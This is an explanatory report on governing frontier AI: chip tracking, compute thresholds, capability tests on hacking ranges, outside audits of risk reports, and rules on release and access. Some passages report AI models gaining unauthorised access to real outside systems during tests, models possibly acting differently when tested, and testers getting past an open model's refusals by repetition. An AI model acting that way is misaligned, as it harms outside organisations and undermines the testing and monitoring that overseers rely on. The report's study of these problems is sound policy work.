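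A customer check adds the customer's identity, owners and purpose, as banks do when someone opens an account. The closest thing in American law is the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look into whether their customers have direct or indirect owners in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The duty continues after the sale. A data centre needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the data centre took no part in the original export.

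The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. To rely on the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running, and ownership records don't show that. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

Nvidia has reportedly begun asking for customer information too. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that a neocloud (a company that buys AI chips and rents out computing time) must tell Nvidia who its customers are and how much capacity each needs before it gets any chips. The account relies on a report in The Information, and Nvidia declined to comment. The neocloud would be giving commercially sensitive information to the supplier that decides whether it can grow.

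In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This would help providers that are worried about a customer, but because reporting would be voluntary, it would do little about providers that want to keep the customer's business.

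Checking every customer would be burdensome, so earlier American proposals applied only to customers using a lot of compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, objects that such a threshold works badly if training can be spread over several facilities, because each provider sees only its own part. Providers could share their records, but then more people would know a customer's entire computing budget.

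### Checking where a chip is

In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signal goes there and back within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari draws on, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain a protected area that could sign the replies.

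Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always whether it is in Singapore or in a Malaysian data centre just across the strait. A location check also can't show who is using the chip over the internet.

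On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool combines data from servers with the time messages take to arrive, and it covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (Prokerala, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date.

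The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would turn this kind of promise into a legal duty. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March, a week after prosecutors charged a server company's co-founder with diverting chips to China. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

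Commerce could choose a mechanism other than a location signal, such as audits at the buyer's site or statements from companies that their chips are accounted for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, accepted such statements only from American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries that kept continuous and secure control of the chips. These options differ a lot in strength, so much of the law's effect would depend on Commerce's choice, which it hasn't made yet.

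In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the one-year deadline far too long. Commerce could fix both problems without new legislation by acting early and writing surprise visits into its rules.

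The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's own staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later supports his account, but it doesn't show that the tool would work on chips whose owners refuse to cooperate.

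Another objection is that adding location features to chips could give attackers a way into the systems that use them, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This reply addresses concerns about spying more than concerns about software flaws. The risk depends heavily on the design, since a feature that only answers a timing signal gives an intruder less to exploit than one that can switch the chip off.

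The Action Fund also argues that tracking would help American exporters, because without it officials must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

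### Meters inside the chip

A meter in the hardware would count the operations a chip performs, so a regulator would no longer have to trust the developer's figure for training compute. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. But engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to tamper with them.

One stronger design puts a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, where it can monitor everything that goes in and out. Another spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Each block would stop working when its licence ran out, so the blocks could switch off the chip as well as meter its use.

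Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. If better methods triple efficiency each year, a training run that takes 50,000 chips today would need about 120 of the same chips by mid-2032.

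A dated count of operations could reveal when a company's next model was coming. Researchers are working on ways to prove a claim about training while disclosing less. In one, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training. An inspector then repeats selected parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and checks whether the results match the snapshots. Nobody has yet made this method secure and efficient enough for a frontier training run.

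Off switches also raise a political problem, because countries that import chips would be giving the United States, or whoever issued the licences, the power to shut down their data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI inspection, can't switch off a member's reactors. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

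Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. Interfering with it would only have to cost companies more than complying. States have far better laboratories, and for them it would be enough that interference left evidence for inspectors to find.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can enter a data centre, count its chips and compare them with a registry. This requires no new technology, and governments have decades of experience with similar visits to nuclear and chemical plants. But inspections take a lot of staff, and inspectors see only what is in the building that day, so a chip count can't tell them what the chips computed earlier.

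Electricity use can help inspectors decide where to go. Fifty thousand H200s, at 700 watts each, draw 35 megawatts before cooling, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared site. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts. Power readings therefore work much better for finding frontier clusters than small ones. Inspectors also can't use them to distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and no published study gives a rate of false alarms.

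### Why concentration helps

Tracking is practical largely because the chips are in few places. In an ordinary training run, chips exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together and link them with very fast connections. A regulator interested in frontier training can therefore concentrate on large data centres and ignore offices and homes.

This advantage shrinks as the number of chips grows, even if the share in large data centres stays the same. Suppose regulators lose track of 2% of the world's AI chips. That is 20,000 chips if one million are in use, but 200,000 if ten million are, which is enough for four training runs of 50,000 chips each. A tracking system would have to become more accurate every year to keep the number of missing chips constant.

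Resale makes chips harder to track. When a data centre buys new chips, its old ones still work and may go to several smaller buyers. The A100 came out in 2020, but 50,000 of them running at 40% of top speed would still perform about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, about three times the EU's threshold. Meters built into new hardware would not cover chips already sold, and software checks would work only on chips that can support them. A registry could include older chips only after someone had located them.

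Tracking is also easier to impose while chip manufacturing is concentrated. The United States can require tracking features because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. If Huawei and other Chinese companies start exporting large numbers of chips, buyers who dislike being tracked will have an alternative.

### Training across many sites

Distributed training, in which computers at separate sites train one model together, could weaken tracking more than resale does. Each site trains its own copy for a while, and the sites then combine their changes. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model the startup Prime Intellect released in 2024, combined their changes about every 38 minutes, so they could be on different continents and use ordinary internet connections.

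INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a larger project in early 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1/80 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and about 1/200 of the American threshold.

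The gap is large but may not last, since compute rose eightfold between the two projects, in about 16 months. At that rate, a distributed run would reach 10^26 FLOP in late 2029. However, two projects are weak evidence of a trend, and combining changes gets harder as more sites join. Ansari reports that researchers are unsure whether these methods can keep up with the frontier, but thinks that if they do, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

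Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require controlling computing in general. This isn't true of today's frontier models, because their developers still need tens of thousands of chips, but it may become true of models that a few hundred scattered chips can train.

Those developers also have reasons to spread their training across several sites, mainly to find enough electricity. Hyperdimensional gives the example of a company that needs ten gigawatts and uses two at each of five sites. Each site would still be enormous and easy to find, but a register that listed them separately would understate the size of the training run. The register would have to count linked sites together, as the November rule on renting chips abroad does.

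## Capability thresholds: rules triggered by what a model can do

A capability threshold depends on tests of what the model itself can do, such as break into a power company's network. A register of chips can show that a company has enough computing power to train a frontier model, but not whether the finished model could do this.

Companies have written most of the thresholds in use today. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own, and the EU's code of practice requires the same of companies that sign its safety chapter. All signatories must assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

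### The steps, with hacking as the example

A capability rule links a feared harm to a consequence in six steps. The table shows these steps for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, and in the EU code, which OpenAI has signed.

| Step | OpenAI's framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Name a harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
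| Define the ability that would enable it | A "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" level | Measurable tiers that the company sets, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Choose a test | The company's own tests and some by outsiders | State-of-the-art tests, normally with some by independent evaluators |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Tests on versions that refuse less | At least as much effort as a realistic attacker could make |
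| Compare the result with the line | Company leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company decides, leaving a margin for uncertainty |
| Impose the consequence | Safeguards before release and, at the Critical level, during development too | The company goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

The EU code lets each company set the thresholds between tiers, so two signatories could put the same model in different tiers. But it requires each company to estimate when its models will reach the next tier and to say in advance what protections that tier would require.

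A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" (carefully defended) critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, so testers can agree on a model's scores and still disagree about its level.

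OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and rated it High. Before releasing the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it announced that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. On 17 November it rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, because under its framework a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. It had already strengthened them for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeded. The company also refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended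 before staff could use it internally.

A law could attach a heavier consequence to the same threshold, such as government review before release. The threshold and the consequence are separate choices, and a company that writes its own rule can change either. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic because the third version of its safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply, which defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

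### Who runs the tests

A company's own staff can examine a model most closely, because they can test it during training, read the records of how colleagues use it and rerun tests that go wrong. But their employer wants to sell the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

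The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release. Between 10 and 13 November, it tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards against hacking (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Four days is short for this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to get through a network, and a model that slow could finish only two consecutive runs in four days, so testers have to run many copies at once.

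The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department and depends on what companies agree to share. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to a November Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now filling in.

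CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics fear officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

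CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. If CAISSI found that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold and told only the White House, nobody else could check whether the rule's consequence followed. A company also couldn't show that officials had rated its model unfairly.

Private evaluators depend on their contracts with the companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR used the model over the internet, as a customer would, and Anthropic gave it a little extra information. METR (2026) wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

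Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis, according to the headline of a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" to tell readers how much an audit can prove. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding expire automatically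 once its main assumptions no longer hold.

### How fast the tests wear out

The UK institute tests hacking on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and its designers deliberately left a way in. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version doubled the success rate and also completed a range that simulates an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

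The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The new range has stronger defences and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
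| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

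Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems have separate administrators, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each computer for intruders. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that their goal was to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research systems, and that they received no help beyond this goal. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

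Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was defending the network. The institute had turned off one Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The models also had no internet access, which made the task harder, and they might have done better with human guidance or a larger budget. The institute calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more.

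The results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The runs are strong evidence that the models can invent attacks and take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold, but the setup mistake makes them weaker evidence that the models can get that foothold from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, lost its usefulness almost as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

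The gap between those two scores shows why a capability rule has to specify how testers draw out a model's best performance. If a duty began at 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would be exempt under the standard setup and covered under the other, so a company that wanted to avoid the duty would have a good reason to prefer the standard setup.

### A worn-out test and a wrong threshold

A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. Saturation is easy to notice, and testers can usually write a harder version of the test without changing the rule. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, gives the example of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The model scored 39% on a new version based on software flaws from the previous three months.

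A misplaced threshold is a more serious failure because regulators can't detect it from test scores. Suppose a rule covered only models that could take over a hardened network unaided, while most of the damage came from criminals using weaker models against poorly defended hospitals. Even if every test were accurate, the rule would miss most of the harm. Someone would have to notice the pattern in the attacks and then persuade the company or legislature to change the threshold.

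The effect of saturation depends on how a test is used. If passing a test triggers a duty, a saturated test brings every new frontier model under the rule, which may be excessive but leaves no dangerous model uncovered. But if a company relies on a model's failures to show that it is safe, saturation removes that evidence. For example, METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it.

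Tests of research ability are becoming less useful in general. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What a test can miss

Test runs can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 5% of its attempts. Ten test runs would all fail about 60% of the time, and the tester might conclude that the model was harmless. An attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Those attempts would cost $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

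Better tools or more time can also turn failure into success. The UK institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by a private evaluator, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The same model then took over Zero Energy in every completed run of the UK institute's test. The two evaluators may define "hardened" differently, and the setup mistake helped the model in the UK test. Still, a regulator who had seen only Irregular's result could reasonably have placed the model below the Critical threshold.

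Models may also perform differently when they are being tested, which makes a low score less reassuring.

Another objection is that nobody knows a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and by then thieves can already steal the weights. Developers can test unfinished versions, and the EU code tells them to run lighter tests at set points, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount, so compute serves as an easy first filter.

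Testing only at release leaves a gap too, because companies use their models internally before then. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A company-wide assessment could cover several unreleased models at once, but it needs far more access than most evaluators get.

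Testing for dangerous abilities can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Their usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a first search of about 141,000 records, which left out the records containing the fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. A law requiring more of this testing would also need rules for isolating the test systems.

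### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some risks are too broad for one test to assess, so companies combine many kinds of evidence to argue that the risks are low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend). Its argument includes the claims that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other protections would probably limit the harm.

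Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

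METR's review was fairly light, since it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's check before publication.

METR judged the risk low because it thought Anthropic's model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument weakens with each more capable model, even if the training and safeguards are just as good. A company that relies on limited capability needs a new argument before its models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR found the other parts of Anthropic's argument less convincing.

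In November, METR reviewed another section of the same report, this time with extensive internal data. The section covers the risk that AI will automate AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

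More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusion.

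Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. Such revisions can be justified, since a definition written before anyone has seen an ability may turn out to be vague. But if a company can revise a threshold as its models approach it, the threshold is a weak constraint unless someone outside the company checks the change.

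### Why capability rules can still outlast compute rules

The main argument for capability thresholds is that they are based directly on what makes a model dangerous. A model that can take over hardened networks is dangerous whether acquiring that ability takes 10^26 FLOP or, a few years later, 10^24. A capability threshold also covers models that learned from a stronger model's output, and models that rely on extra computing time when they answer, if testers allow that time.

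The EU's compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but leaves out the more capable DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp unless the Commission designates it separately. A rule based on general ability would rank DeepSeek's model higher. A test of hacking or biology skills could directly measure whether the models are dangerous, which neither of these rules would do.

A definition based on ability can keep up with changes in the world. If companies use AI to fix their software, a "hardened" network in 2028 will be harder to break into than Zero Energy is today, and a model will need more skill to meet the same definition. Testers can replace the range without rewriting the rule.

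That only works if somebody keeps building new ranges. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the UK institute needed about that long to build Zero Energy. If testers start on a harder test only after a new model comes out, the next model may be out before the test is ready. To avoid this, they would have to build tests for abilities that no model has yet, and CAISSI would have to do so on an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

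## Access: who may use a model, and when it may be released

When a model crosses a capability threshold, access to it is usually limited to certain users. Suppose a water company's security engineer and an extortionist both ask a model to find a way into the same pump-control software. Their requests could be identical, so a provider that wants to help only the engineer has to know who is asking. If it can't find out, it can delay the model's release until the engineer has had time to fix the software.

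### Six forms of control

The table runs from the mildest form to the strictest.

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and filters | The provider bans some uses, and software blocks suspicious requests | Attackers reword their requests, and defenders get refusals too |
| Identity checks | Customers prove who they are | Criminals can use stolen accounts |
| Higher access for vetted users | Approved organisations get abilities that others don't | Someone has to choose the organisations |
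| Staged release | The provider starts with a small group and widens it | It only delays wider use |
| Review before release | Government or outside testers examine the model first | It takes time and depends on good tests |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops running the model for some or all customers | It fails once others have the weights |

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of its restricted Mythos model. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public model has filters that send some requests to a weaker model. A student writing an essay would never notice such a filter, but the water company's engineer would, because the filter can't distinguish the engineer's requests from the extortionist's.

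Identity checks and vetting help with this problem. Identity checks also make bans more effective, since a banned customer who can sign up anonymously can return the next day under another name.

### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs only on computers the provider controls, so the provider can shut it down for everyone at once. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 after an order from the Commerce Department.

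A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option permanently, because copies can run on private machines, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, and may not even need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

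Lawful users also value open models because nobody can withdraw them. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue it, whereas a hospital that relies on a hosted model could lose access within hours.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the best-known example of vetted access. The company judged that Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

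Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start. By May, after only weeks, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. The company also extended the project to India and 14 other countries. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

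The number of flaws found doesn't show how many attacks the project prevented. A flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who publish a fix weeks before distributing it may therefore lose part of their head start.

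It's also unclear how much the partners' success depended on having this model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a major advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them, which is mostly what defenders need to do. If the partners could have found many of the same flaws with public models, the restriction did more to keep a tool from attackers than to give defenders something new.

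### American review before release

Anthropic decided on its own who could use Mythos Preview. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the government take part in such decisions if the developer agrees.

The process starts with classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

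The public could wait longer than 30 days, because partners usually get access before general release (Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). If the government took the full 30 days and the partners had three weeks, the public would wait more than seven weeks. A draft of the order had proposed 90 days for the government alone. The White House cut this after pushback from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

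Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and went over it with selected companies three days later. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

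The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't know which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, who the trusted partners are or how officials reach their decisions. Officials have a good reason to hide the hacking tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners.

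Formally, the government can't stop a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) cites the law firm WilmerHale's view that developers decide whether to take part in the review and when to release. A company doesn't have to wait the full 30 days, or even until the testers have finished.

Officials had more influence over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 than this suggests. Citing the *Financial Times*, 赵 reports in *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？* that the government had OpenAI open the model only to vetted groups at first, with wider release expected the following week. This was in early summer, weeks before the framework existed. The Commerce Department had just shown with Anthropic that it could use export controls against a model. OpenAI was also expected to go public soon, and an open dispute with the government could have frightened investors.

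Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Tech Times notes that their customers include federal agencies, defence contractors and banks, which may trust a model more if the government has tested it. The Next Web calls the combination of secret tests, secret thresholds and a preview period "a de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly challenge.

For the largest American companies, then, voluntary review can work much like approval. But OpenAI had already said in June that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and the delay to GPT-5.6 was short. Voluntary compliance will be harder to secure when officials ask a company to wait for months while a rival is about to release something similar. The MONITOR Act would make federal approval mandatory before release.

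### The European power to recall a model

The EU can act after a model is on sale. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the recall power as the last of three steps. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can first demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Only then would it normally ask the provider to change or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses to hand over information or allow an evaluation risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for other breaches is 3% of turnover, which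 would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion.

The provider can also offer a compromise, such as a promise to stop the model writing attack code for customers in the EU who haven't proved their identity. The Commission can make such a promise legally binding and close the case, which would keep the model available to everyone else.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission prefers technical discussions with providers and says they will continue. Christoph compares this with the EU's law on large online platforms, where none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He also notes that the unit responsible for the most powerful models is small. One outside report recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

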